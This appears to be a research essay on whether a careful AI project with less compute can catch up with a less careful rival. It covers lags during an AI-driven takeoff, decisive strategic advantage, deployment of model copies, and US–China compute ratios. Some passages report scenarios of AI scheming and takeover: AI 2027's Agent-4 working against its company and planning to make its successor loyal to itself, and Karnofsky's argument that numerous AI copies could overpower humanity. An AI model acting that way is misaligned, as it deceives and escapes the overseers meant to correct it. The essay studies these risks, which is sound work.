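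The careful project could still use distillation if other developers released models it could lawfully learn from. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling partly on data generated by Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, whereas the owners of GPT and Claude prohibit this use of their outputs. If Lambert is right that the best teacher is often a smaller model, the careful project may lose little by using an open one. This works less well for abilities that only the leader has, such as those in a field where open models are still weak.

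The less careful project can also close some channels. It can stop publishing and, as Epoch AI points out, keep its most powerful models for itself or for selected customers. Knowledge would still leak through hiring and gossip, and just knowing that something is possible helps. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But in both cases outsiders could study a released system. If the less careful project used its best model only for its own research, a careful project might not know what to reproduce.

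Knowledge also flows from followers to leaders, which Gan's model leaves out. Companies with plenty of compute read the academic literature and hire from smaller competitors. A careful project may share more than most. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants companies to publish nearly all the code and results from a fixed share of their compute, so that nobody can pass off secret capability research as safety work. If a careful project did this while its rival published nothing, most of the knowledge passing between them could go to the rival.

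Losing access to the leader's discoveries is a much bigger problem when the leader keeps advancing. In Gan's full version, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the time needed to catch up with a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9. With an advancing leader, the standing lag is inversely proportional to the diffusion rate, so in the constant-speed case it doubles from 6 months to 12, though most of that increase would take a year or more to develop.

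Without diffusion, the lag would keep growing. Gan's original follower, whose own research runs at a fifth of the leader's speed, would go from 6 months behind to almost 16 in the first year. If the elasticity is 0.5, a careful project with a fifth of the leader's research compute would do research at 0.45 of the leader's speed and would be 12.6 months behind by then.

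## The view that a short lag is decisive once AI does the research

By current estimates, a careful project with a fifth of its rival's compute needs about 7 to 11 months to match the rival's present model. Some forecasters doubt it will have that long. Once AI systems do most AI research, each better model speeds up work on the next, so a rival with a lead of a few months could pull far ahead while the careful project is still reproducing the rival's earlier model.

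In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the leader covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months. By the end it is advancing 28 times as fast as at the start. Better models account for a tenfold increase and additional chips for the rest. The table shows where followers with various lags are on the scale from 0 to 1 when the leader finishes.

| Follower's lag when the leader finishes | Follower's capability |
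|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.29 |
| 3 months | 0.49 |
| 1.5 months | 0.67 |
| 1 month | 0.75 |
| 2 weeks | 0.86 |

A follower can be catching up and still arrive too late. Suppose it starts six months behind and cuts its lag by about a week every month, so it would catch up at month 24. When the leader finishes at month 18, the follower is only six weeks behind but has covered two-thirds of the scale.

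These followers are assumed to keep up. Gan's follower, which relies mostly on diffusion, does worse than most of them. If both sides race, under Gan's equations it is just over a third of the way along the scale when the leader finishes. Its lag has by then shrunk to a little under five months, but it needs another nine and a half months to reach the top, because diffusion fades once the leader stops.

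Gan points out that the model of research progress does not by itself establish that a temporary lead is decisive. Establishing that also requires an argument about what a leader could do with its advantage.

### How long a decisive lead has to be

Kokotajlo (2019) made an early version of that argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A project has a *decisive strategic advantage* if it could take over the world, whether or not it tries. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected the transition to advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread over many competing projects. People often concluded from this that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture but thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could.

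The argument starts from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Leads of about a year are already normal in technology, and an AI company can keep its discoveries secret more easily than a whole economy can. England failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, whereas the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

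In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew part of this argument because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, a project with a constant lag falls further behind in discoveries as both projects accelerate, but not in time. But suppose the leading project makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public research, which speeds up both projects equally. Its advantage in discoveries still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

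On Gan's scale, a follower that stays six months behind is at 0.29 when the leader finishes. If it instead stays 0.058 behind, the gap it started with, it is at 0.94 and its lag has fallen to less than a week. The danger of a short lag therefore depends on how much of the leader's acceleration the follower does not share. A company that uses an unreleased model to do its research gets a speed-up that its rivals do not, which makes the case of the two cars more plausible for a takeoff than it was for the Industrial Revolution.

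Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive. He guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in discoveries rather than in time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. If so, the correction matters less, because a lead in discoveries can keep growing while the lead in time shrinks.

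### Two months behind in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, turned the argument into a month-by-month story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its domestic rivals by three to nine months. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is six months behind in mid-2026. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind.

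By then, however, OpenBrain gets much more research done in two months. In early 2026, its AI systems speed up its algorithmic progress to 1.5 times the pace of human researchers alone. The multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August. DeepCent's original six-month lag therefore equaled about nine months of algorithmic progress at the human pace, while its two-month lag equals between 20 and 50 months. DeepCent's AI systems speed up its research only tenfold, so it is still falling further behind.

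OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, nine months later in December. A project with a fifth of the leader's training compute would need longer than that, 11.4 months, to repeat a four-month training run. A follower six months behind in December would have the systems OpenBrain had in June, which outperform human programmers but cannot yet do all the work of the best AI researchers.

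In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo still expected roughly the same sequence of events, but with no company as far ahead as OpenBrain. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead judged the assumed six-month Chinese lag "basically right", though it was about four months on one index of capabilities.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, December 2026) applied the same reasoning to policy. Amodei had proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland supported the idea but estimated that it would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers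 are more than a year or two from knowing with confidence how to make a superintelligent system pursue the right goals.

The American lead is much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project estimates it at four to eight months, so even a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up much or all of it if China kept going. Lifland concludes that safety probably requires an international agreement, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate one. If China refused, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

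Lifland's conclusion is worse for a careful project that is behind, because such a project has no lead to use for safety work and slowing down would not delay its rival. It has to catch up before the takeoff or persuade the rival to slow down too. But the conclusion depends on a judgment about how long safety research will take as well as on the length of the lead. If a few months of safety research with powerful AI systems were enough, a lead of four to eight months could be useful.

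### The condition for a software-driven acceleration

The argument also depends on progress continuing to accelerate, which automation alone does not guarantee. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether software could improve faster and faster with a fixed number of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort.

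Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to software research:

returns = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

If the returns are above one, doubling the research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. Once AI systems do the research, better software supplies that extra effort, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the returns are below one, progress may jump when AI takes over the research, but it then slows down again. Eth and Davidson compared past software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that the returns are probably above one. In one of their examples, image-recognition software became 18 times as efficient to run between 2012 and 2017, a doubling every 15 months.

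How much a lag matters depends largely on whether AI does the research. Suppose AI takes three months to double a leader's research speed for the first time, and the follower goes through the same stages three months later. The table shows their positions after the leader's fifth doubling, when the leader does research 32 times as fast as at the start.

| Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for five doublings | Leader's research speed, relative to the follower's |
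|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times | 8.3 months | 7.3 times |
| The same | 15 months | 2 times |
| 1.2 times | 22.3 months | 1.4 times |

The same three-month lag leaves the follower far slower in the top row and fairly close in the bottom one. The 0.7 comes from the model behind *AI 2027*. The 1.2 is the median of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model when only the AI's *research taste* improves, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Successive doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of the simulations, and 17 per cent were at least as explosive as *AI 2027*. The full model also includes more chips and better coding, so its takeoffs are faster than with research taste alone.

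At the time, Lifland himself gave a 30 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60 per cent chance of doing so in less than three. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that software alone would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would fit in more than ten. A six-month lag would equal 18 months of progress at the recent pace if AI advanced by three years' worth each year, and five years if it advanced by ten. A rough calculation in the full paper puts the chance of an acceleration faster than the median scenario behind *AI 2027* at about 20 per cent, whereas the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of one at least that fast at 38 per cent.

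Forecasts have since moved towards an early start. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect an AI system that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Christiano has also changed position. He now expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

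METR's estimate is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but weaker evidence about the doublings after full automation, which determine whether a lag of a few months becomes a huge gap.

### What could keep a short lag from being decisive

A limited supply of chips may slow the acceleration. AI researchers need chips for experiments, and training each new model can take months however quickly its designers work. Eth and Davidson think that more efficient algorithms could shorten both the experiments and the training. The AI Futures Project first included retraining time in its model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely. Even in *AI 2027*, speeding up algorithmic research tenfold makes overall progress only about five times as fast, because the supply of chips grows at its usual rate. A slower takeoff gives a follower more time, but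 a shortage of chips does the most harm to the project that has fewer of them.

Theft or imitation could also erase a lead. A stolen model immediately gives the thief the leader's current capability, and the theft in *AI 2027* takes less than two hours. But if the leader is accelerating, a single theft may not be enough for the follower to keep up. Suppose Gan's follower steals the leader's model at month 16 and jumps from 0.24 to 0.60 on the capability scale. When the leader finishes two months later, the follower is still only about two-thirds of the way to the finish. To keep up, it would have to steal again or get the leader's new discoveries as they appeared. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that leaks would not speed up as much as research, since people and institutions would stay much the same, but he later doubted that this was enough to preserve a lead.

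Being first helps a project only if it can control the AI it has built. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company and asks to stop using it. Others object that their rival DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself, which would give Agent-4 control of the leading AI in place of OpenBrain.

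Gan's scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed, with three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability scale. On these assumptions, a less careful leader would be more likely to cause a catastrophe than to benefit from its lead, and a careful project that gave up its precautions to overtake it would run much the same risk.

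## The view that the number of deployed AI systems matters more than the lag

A project that catches up with its rival's model may still be able to run far fewer copies of it. On this view, the shortage of copies matters more than the delay because the number of copies is more sensitive to compute. In the earlier calculation of a repeated training run, a project with a tenth of the leader's training compute had to wait only 2.8 times as long as a project with half. But if two projects have the same model, the one with five times the deployment compute can run five times as many copies. A project can make up for a lack of chips by training for longer, but it has no similar way to run more copies at one time.

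RAND estimated in 2025 that the United States had about ten times China's total compute and could therefore run about ten times as many AI systems as "virtual employees", in fields from drug discovery to AI research. It expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but argued that this would not be decisive. In 2026 the AI Futures Project still put the American lead at four to eight months, so RAND's scenario, in which the two countries have equally capable models but unequal numbers of them, remains hypothetical.

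### Nine to one and seventeen to one

Parrack makes the same argument with a ratio of nine to one in total compute, as of October 2026. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. Parrack thinks this would let the United States put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. For example, if China used half of its AI for attacks, the United States could assign three defenders to each attacker and still have 15 times as many AI workers as China for everything else.

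Parrack calls nine to one "something of a floor", because research takes a larger share of the smaller side's chips. Let China have 1 unit of compute and the United States 9. If China puts half a unit into research and the United States matches that amount once, the ratio of what they have left is

(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

The United States could even do twice as much research as China and still have 16 times as much compute left over.

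The figure of 17 is based on American companies matching China's research only once between them. Parrack writes that each leading American company could match it with a small fraction of its own compute, but then the total compute used rises with the number of companies. If n companies each use half a unit, the ratio falls to 18 − n, which is 13 to one for five companies. If those five hold all the American compute in equal shares, each has 1.8 units and needs 28 per cent of them to match China, which is more than a small fraction. The ratio returns to 17 if China's research is also divided among five companies and each American company matches only one of them.

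A careful project with fewer chips than its rival also has to divide them between research and running models. If it has a fifth of the rival's compute, and the rival uses 20 per cent of its compute for research, the careful project would need all of its compute to match that research and would have none left to run the resulting model.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

After a project finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. The number of copies depends on how much computation it takes to train the model and to run it. A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each *active parameter*, meaning a parameter the model uses for that token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token because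 it also includes calculating how to adjust the parameters.

Take a model with 1 trillion active parameters that a project trains on 50 trillion tokens in 100 days:

training run = 6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ operations

speed of the cluster = 3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 8.64 million seconds = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

one copy at 50 tokens a second = 2 × 10¹² × 50 = 10¹⁴ operations per second

Dividing the second line by the third gives about 350,000 copies. The number of parameters cancels out, because a larger model costs proportionally more both to train and to run:

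copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second per copy)

A follower with a fifth of the chips would need 500 days to train the same model by the same methods, and could then run about 70,000 copies. If better methods became available during the run, the follower would finish sooner, but it could run more copies only if those methods also reduced the compute each copy needs.

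An older estimate is much higher. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that AI systems with merely human abilities could overpower humanity by force of numbers. Karnofsky calculated that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He used the same figure as the example above for running one copy, 10¹⁴ operations per second, but put the training run at 10³⁰ operations, about 3,300 times as many as in the example. Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years of work, compared with 95,000 years in the example.

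Karnofsky took these figures from a report that tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI would need, and he imagined such AI arriving around 2036. The essay's number is therefore a forecast based on a very expensive training run. If developers reach human-level AI with a much smaller run, they will have far fewer copies at first.

All these figures assume that the project still has its training chips. If it rented them and spent its whole budget on training, it would need more money to run the model at scale. Investors would probably provide that money for a model that could do most human work, but a careful project may find it harder to raise if its model only matches one already on sale.

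### Slower chips and human equivalents

The figure of 350,000 also assumes that chips are as efficient when running a model as when training it, which they usually aren't. During training, a cluster processes many tokens at once, whereas a running model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and a record of the text so far from memory. Much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle during this step, especially when the text is long. Developers can reduce the idle time by serving many users at once.

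Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, assumes that chips running models achieve 5 to 30 per cent of their maximum speed. If the training run achieved 40 per cent, the cluster in the example could run between 43,000 and 260,000 copies. Running the model at lower numerical precision than in training could recover some of the lost speed.

Memory limits can also make the ratio of copies differ from the ratio of compute. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips by their memory and the connections between them as well as by operations per second. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the total capacity to run AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could thus run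 about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. If a careful project had a fifth of its rival's operations per second, and its chips were a year behind in agents per unit of compute, it could run only about a ninth as many copies.

Translating copies into human workers adds much more uncertainty. Epoch AI's first method assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day, as much as 18 people. The second method is based on how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 used on software tasks that take people an hour, which puts a human working day at 0.8 to 8 million tokens. The same copy then does the work of between half a worker and five workers, and 350,000 copies do the work of between 190,000 and 1.9 million workers.

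The two methods together suggested that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers in 2025, assuming an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the models could already do. The top of the range is about 750 times the bottom, but most of this uncertainty cancels out when comparing two projects with the same model. A rival with a fifth of OpenAI's deployment compute could deploy a fifth as many workers, which is about 1.4 million if OpenAI could deploy 7 million, or 80,000 if OpenAI could deploy 400,000.

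Speed matters as much as the number of copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company would be able to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027 with 6 per cent of its compute. That is only about three times the number in the example, but each copy would write 500 words a second, so together they would produce nearly 40 times as much text. The forecast depends on specialised chips and large improvements in efficiency.

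### Moving chips from research to deployment

A project can deploy more copies before a training run ends by taking chips away from research. Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure gives 64 per cent of a company's compute to capability research and 19 per cent to customers. In a second split, capability research falls to 19 per cent and customers get 51 per cent, which multiplies the compute serving customers by 2.7. Most of the rest goes to safety and other non-capability research and to *safeguard classifiers*, programs that watch for misuse. Larsen and Dean propose such a shift as a way of slowing AI progress.

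If the company moved all its capability research compute to serving customers, deployment would get 83 per cent of its compute, or 4.4 times as much as before. More customers also need more monitoring, so if the classifiers grew in proportion, deployment would rise 3.8-fold instead. The AI Futures Project has suggested requiring a similar shift during a pause, with companies using all their compute to run models.

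The shift looks impressive at first for a careful project that is behind. In this example, the project has 1 unit of compute, its rival has 5, and both start with the first split. The table shows how much compute each then uses to serve customers.

| What the projects do | Careful follower | Less careful leader | Follower relative to leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the first split | 0.19 | 0.95 | 20% |
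| Follower cuts research to 19% | 0.51 | 0.95 | 54% |
| Follower ends research | 0.83 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Follower ends research, leader cuts its own to 19% | 0.83 | 2.55 | 33% |
| Both end research | 0.83 | 4.15 | 20% |

If the follower ends its research, it can serve almost as many customers as a leader with five times its chips, but only while the leader keeps most of its chips in research. The leader could restore a two-to-one advantage by moving 14 per cent of its compute from research to serving customers, which is less than a quarter of what it uses for research. If research speed rises with the square root of research compute, the leader's research would slow by only about 12 per cent.

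The follower gives up any chance of catching up by its own efforts in return for its extra copies. If it was six months behind and its model stops improving, it will be a year behind six months later. It also stops finding ways to run its models at lower cost. If the leader's research cuts the cost of running a given level of capability by two-thirds each year, the leader gains as much in 16 months as the follower gained by ending its research, and continues to gain after that. Moving the chips back to training may also be harder than moving them away was.

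These drawbacks are smaller in a short emergency. A careful project might pause its research for a few weeks to run thousands of extra copies that look for weaknesses in its computer systems. In a longer contest, the reallocation is much more useful to a careful project that has more chips than its rival. Suppose all American companies adopted Larsen and Dean's second split while Chinese companies kept the first. If the United States had nine times China's total compute, it would have 24 times China's compute for serving customers and still have 2.7 times its compute for capability research. So if the United States has room to slow down, as Parrack claims, it would not have to choose between research and deployment.

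### What the copies earn and discover

Deployed copies also earn money, which buys chips. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A follower that used its research chips to serve customers instead would roughly quadruple its sales if prices held. It seems plausible that they would hold if only one company did this at present, since Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

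It is less clear that prices would hold if every developer did the same. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated from projected memory chip shipments for 2025 through 2027 that the world's new hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models. Working day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

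If a fifth of this compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion at the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster than that, prices will have to fall or chips will sit idle. A careful project that relied on extra sales to pay for catching up would then earn less than it expected.

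In a separate report, RAND uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for an early lead that becomes permanent because deployment and reinvestment keep widening it. Having more copies is not enough to widen the lead. If both projects earn the same amount per chip and reinvest the same share, a compute ratio of five to one stays at five to one. The leader has to earn more per chip, for example because customers pay more for a better model. If its compute then grows 2.5-fold a year while the follower's doubles, the ratio rises to 7.8 to one after two years. A lag in quality can therefore eventually reduce the follower's share of deployed copies.

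Copies can also shorten or lengthen the lag by doing AI research. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the leading AI companies had about 10,000 employees in total in 2025. One per cent of OpenAI's 7 million potential digital workers would have been seven times as many, although the digital workers could do only some of the employees' tasks. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has since risen sharply.

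Larsen and Dean count copies that do research as capability compute. They also count customer conversations that a company later uses for training, which take up 2 per cent of compute in their sample disclosure. If they left out the research copies, a less careful project could announce that it had moved its chips to deployment and use many of the new copies to design its next model. More copies would not speed up research in proportion, however, because they would still need chips for their experiments.

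### Can many weaker copies replace a stronger model?

The comparison so far has been between two projects with equally good models. But a follower by definition has a weaker model, and several copies of it can replace a stronger one only on some tasks. This works best when the weaker model sometimes completes the task and the result is easy to check, as with a program that can be tested. The project can then run many copies and keep the first success.

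Suppose the leader's model succeeds in half of its attempts. The table shows how many attempts a weaker model needs for at least the same chance of success, and how many tasks a project with the weaker model would complete if it could run nine times as many copies. The figures apply if attempts are independent and take equally long, and if checking them takes no resources.

| Weaker model's success rate | Attempts needed for a 50 per cent chance | Tasks completed with nine times as many copies, relative to the leader |
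|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 4.5 times |
| 10% | 7 | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 14 | 0.9 times |
| 1% | 69 | 0.18 times |
| 0% | No number is enough | None |

Having nine times as many copies makes up for a weaker model as long as that model succeeds at least a ninth as often as the stronger one. This supports Parrack's position even if the United States slows down so much that its models fall somewhat behind China's, a case that Parrack's comparison at equal capability leaves out. But the advantage disappears quickly when tasks become too hard for the weaker model. Real attempts are also less independent than the table assumes, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

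Evidence from 2026 supports both parts of this view. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A project does not need the best model for this kind of task, and a project that can afford more runs can attack more targets. Defenders can use the same method to identify the most urgent fixes.

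Results on office work, however, suggest that counts of "AI workers" overstate how much human work the systems can replace. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models some of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The first two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The test did not measure what a large team of copies could do together. Epoch AI had noted a year earlier that models failed at many human tasks no matter how much compute they used.

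Neither result directly measures how much extra compute a weaker model needs to match a stronger one. A direct test would give both models the same tasks, increase the compute per attempt and the number of attempts, and compare the cost per success. The answer would also change over time. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology fell. Many copies of last year's model may therefore soon cost less than a few copies of this year's.

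A follower could take advantage of this by running a smaller model that needs less compute. Li and Bye calculate that the hardware in their estimate could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model. This is roughly 11 to 57 times as many as it could run using the most capable models. A project with a fifth of its rival's deployment compute could therefore run at least twice as many agents if the rival used only its best model.

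But the rival can also run models that use little compute. For each task, it can choose the model with the most successes per unit of compute, and where that is a low-compute model, it again has five times as many copies. A careful project with a weaker model and fewer chips therefore cannot make up for the weaker model by running more copies, unless its rival keeps most of its chips out of deployment. The argument from numbers works for a careful project that has lost its lead but still has many more chips than its rival.

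Even then, how much extra copies help depends on the capability gap that the lag produces. When progress is slow, a model six months behind may succeed slightly less often on most tasks, and nine times as many copies would more than compensate. Near the end of the takeoff in Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind has covered only 29 per cent of the capability scale when the leader reaches the top. The leader's model could then do tasks at which the follower's model always fails, and extra copies would not help with those.

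## Which compute ratio to use, and the lags actually observed

Estimates of America's compute advantage over China range from less than 2:1 to more than 40:1. Most of them can be right at once, because some count all the chips in a country while others count one company's share, one data centre or one year's production. Which ratio a project should use depends on the question it is trying to answer.

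### What the national ratios count

In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. The group expected the resulting five-to-one ratio between the United States and China to hold through 2027.

Later estimates are higher. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The technology analyst Dan Wang gave the same ratio in Freedom Frequency in November 2026. Parrack estimates nine to one, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects about eight to one for the end of 2026 in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*.

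These estimates disagree less than they seem to. The American share is almost the same at five to one as at seven to one. Most of the difference comes from China's share, which is so small that a few percentage points change the ratio a great deal. If the United States has 72 per cent, a Chinese share of 12 per cent gives six to one and 8 per cent gives nine to one. Nobody knows China's share that precisely, partly because smugglers supply some of the chips.

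Adding up different chips also requires a common unit. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, uses the *H100-equivalent*, a chip's peak number of operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit leaves out memory and the connections between chips, both of which matter for running copies.

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad could change the ratio much more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that they could be renting from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. If the United States has 72 per cent of the 20 million and China has 10 per cent, they have 14.4 million and 2 million. Counting 670,000 of the American chips as Chinese lowers the ratio from 7.2 to 5.1, and counting 2.1 million lowers it to 3. The upper limit of 9 million would give Chinese companies about twice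 as much compute as American companies would have left. That is hard to believe when Wang describes China as severely short of compute, but renting far fewer chips would still lower the ratio considerably.

Production ratios are the largest. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. The Hudson Institute cites a wider gap from the Institute for Progress, which expects American production in 2026 to equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's to equal 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to one. But China also uses foreign chips, so these ratios reflect the domestic supply it would have to rely on if it lost access to them, and are a poor guide to what its companies can train today.

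An estimate based on spending is lower. The AI Futures Project reported that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimated that export controls made compute 60 per cent more expensive for them. Together, these figures imply that Chinese companies were buying a little less than a sixth as much compute as American ones.

### From countries to single projects

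Individual companies train models, and neither country has put all its chips into one project. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. On those figures, Google had about 15 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and OpenAI had five to ten times as much, regardless of the national ratio.

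Parrack's ratio for one leading American company against a Chinese counterpart is about 3.5 to one, much lower than the ten to one that the Institute for Progress projects for the top five companies in each country. If both groups divided their compute equally, each American company would have ten times as much as its Chinese counterpart. So either the Chinese company in Parrack's pair must have more chips than is typical in China, or the American one must have fewer than is typical in America. The second is quite possible, since cloud companies own most of the American chips and rent many of them out.

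The ratio can be larger still for research compute alone. OpenAI's 2024 spending on it was 23 times that of Z.ai and 35 times that of MiniMax, both small Chinese developers (see the section on diffusion). For a single training run, the size of a company's largest data centre may matter more than its total compute, though less so if it can spread training over several sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent as much compute as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

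Pooling compute, by contrast, can narrow the gap between the leading projects. In *Why America wins*, the AI Futures Project supposes that China puts two-thirds of its chips, or 10 per cent of the world's compute, into one national project. American compute stays divided among companies, the largest of which has 15 to 20 per cent of the world total. The ratio between the two leading projects is then only 1.5 or 2 to one, although the national ratio is still five to one. In the scenario, China starts pooling in 2026, but in October 2026 Parrack still treated this as a possibility.

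Careful companies could pool their chips too. Three companies that each have a fifth as much compute as a less careful leader could jointly train one model with three-fifths as much compute as the leader has.

| Estimate | Date of the figures | What it compares | Ratio, US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | All advanced AI chips | 5 to 1 |
| Bogaart and colleagues | 2022 to November 2026 | Where AI compute ended up | About 7 to 1 |
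| Freedom Frequency (Wang) | November 2026 | National compute capacity | About 7 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2026, projected | National compute | About 8 to 1 |
| Parrack | October 2026 | National compute | About 9 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2026, projected | Top five companies | 10 to 1 |
| Parrack | October 2026 | One leading company against one | About 3.5 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 to 2027, scenario | Leading company against a pooled Chinese project | 1.5 to 2 to 1 |
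| Denain and Wu | 2024 and 2025 | Research compute spending, OpenAI against Z.ai and MiniMax | 23 and 35 to 1 |
| Cottier and Bye | November 2026 | One large data centre against one | About 14 to 1 |
| Somala and Bye | September 2026 | Production, Nvidia against Huawei | About 25 to 1 |

The best ratio for estimating when a project will match a rival's model is that of the two projects' own research compute, including rented chips. National deployment compute better measures how many AI workers each country could run. Parrack therefore rightly uses the national ratio of nine to one in the argument about AI defenders and attackers, but a single American company that has fallen behind cannot count on having that ratio over its rival when it tries to catch up.

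### Converting a ratio into months

A compute ratio can also be expressed as a lead in time. If the leader's compute has been doubling at a steady rate, the time since it had as much as the follower has now is

lead in compute = doubling time × log₂(compute ratio)

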